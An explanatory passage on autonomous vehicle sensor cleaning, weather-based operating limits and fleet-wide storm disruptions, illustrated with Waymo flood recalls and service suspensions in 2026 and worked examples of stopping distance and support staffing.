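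A cleaning system can itself become a common cause of failure. A camera covered in washer fluid for 1.5 seconds provides no useful image for 42 metres at 100 km/h, so the car should clean its sensors one at a time. The sensors may also share a tank. If ten sensors each use 20 millilitres every five minutes on a salted road, they need 2.4 litres an hour and empty a five-litre tank in about two hours (these figures are invented). Every sensor then starts to get dirty at the same time. The monitor should therefore track the fluid level, the pump and the heaters, and the car should plan a stop before the fluid runs out.

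Heaters work best if they switch on before ice forms. If they start late, the car should not rely on the radar's full range until the meltwater has run off its cover.

### Weather limits

No cleaning system can keep sensors working in all weather, so the operational design domain needs limits that the car can check. The time budget helps set these limits. Suppose a company sets a minimum motorway speed of 60 km/h because faster traffic might hit slower cars from behind. On a wet road that allows braking at 5 m/s², a car that reacts in half a second needs 36 metres to stop from that speed. If the sensors' usable range is less than 36 metres plus a margin for thicker patches of fog, the car shouldn't be on the motorway.

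Waymo says it combines limits on its service with adjustments by each car. The company reports that its cars drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it has logged tens of thousands of miles in snow. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and it reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also collects weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the city. Before Waymo expands its service, it sets guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions. Waymo's account omits the specific limits, such as the lowest visibility or the heaviest snowfall, so outsiders can't check them against the range of the sensors.

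Detecting a hazard early helps only if the car then responds strongly enough. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Flooding is more a road hazard than a sensor failure. Waymo recalled the driving system in all 3,791 affected vehicles. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits and changed the maps to keep the cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high.

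### When one storm affects the whole fleet

The recall covered every driverless vehicle because they all ran the same system. Weather can also affect a large part of a fleet at once. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities after flood incidents and forecasts of more rain, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

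On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere reported that their car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that they could no longer reach the support line. Waymo then suspended the service for the rest of the day.

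Stopping at a flooded street may be the right decision for a single car, but when many cars stop at once, they block traffic and may all need help. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally needs one five-minute support call every 50 hours. That makes 20 calls an hour, which keeps fewer than two operators busy on average. If a storm makes every car stop six times an hour, close to the rate the passenger reported, and each stop needs a call, the company needs 500 operators. It will have too few if it planned staffing as though each car's problems were independent of the others'. Multiplying the miss rates of two sensors gives the wrong answer in fog for the same reason.

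Five days later, at 4 am on 23 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because severe storms and unusually high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing before the storms arrived meant no passengers would be stranded in Waymo's cars, but it also left them without the service for longer, including at times when the roads may have been passable.

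A fleet operator has to decide early to suspend service because cars need time to finish their trips and return to the depot. If a trip can last 40 minutes and the drive back another 20, the company has to stop accepting passengers at least an hour before the roads become unsafe, which requires a forecast. Each car also needs its own monitor, because fog can fill one valley while the nearest weather station reports clear air.
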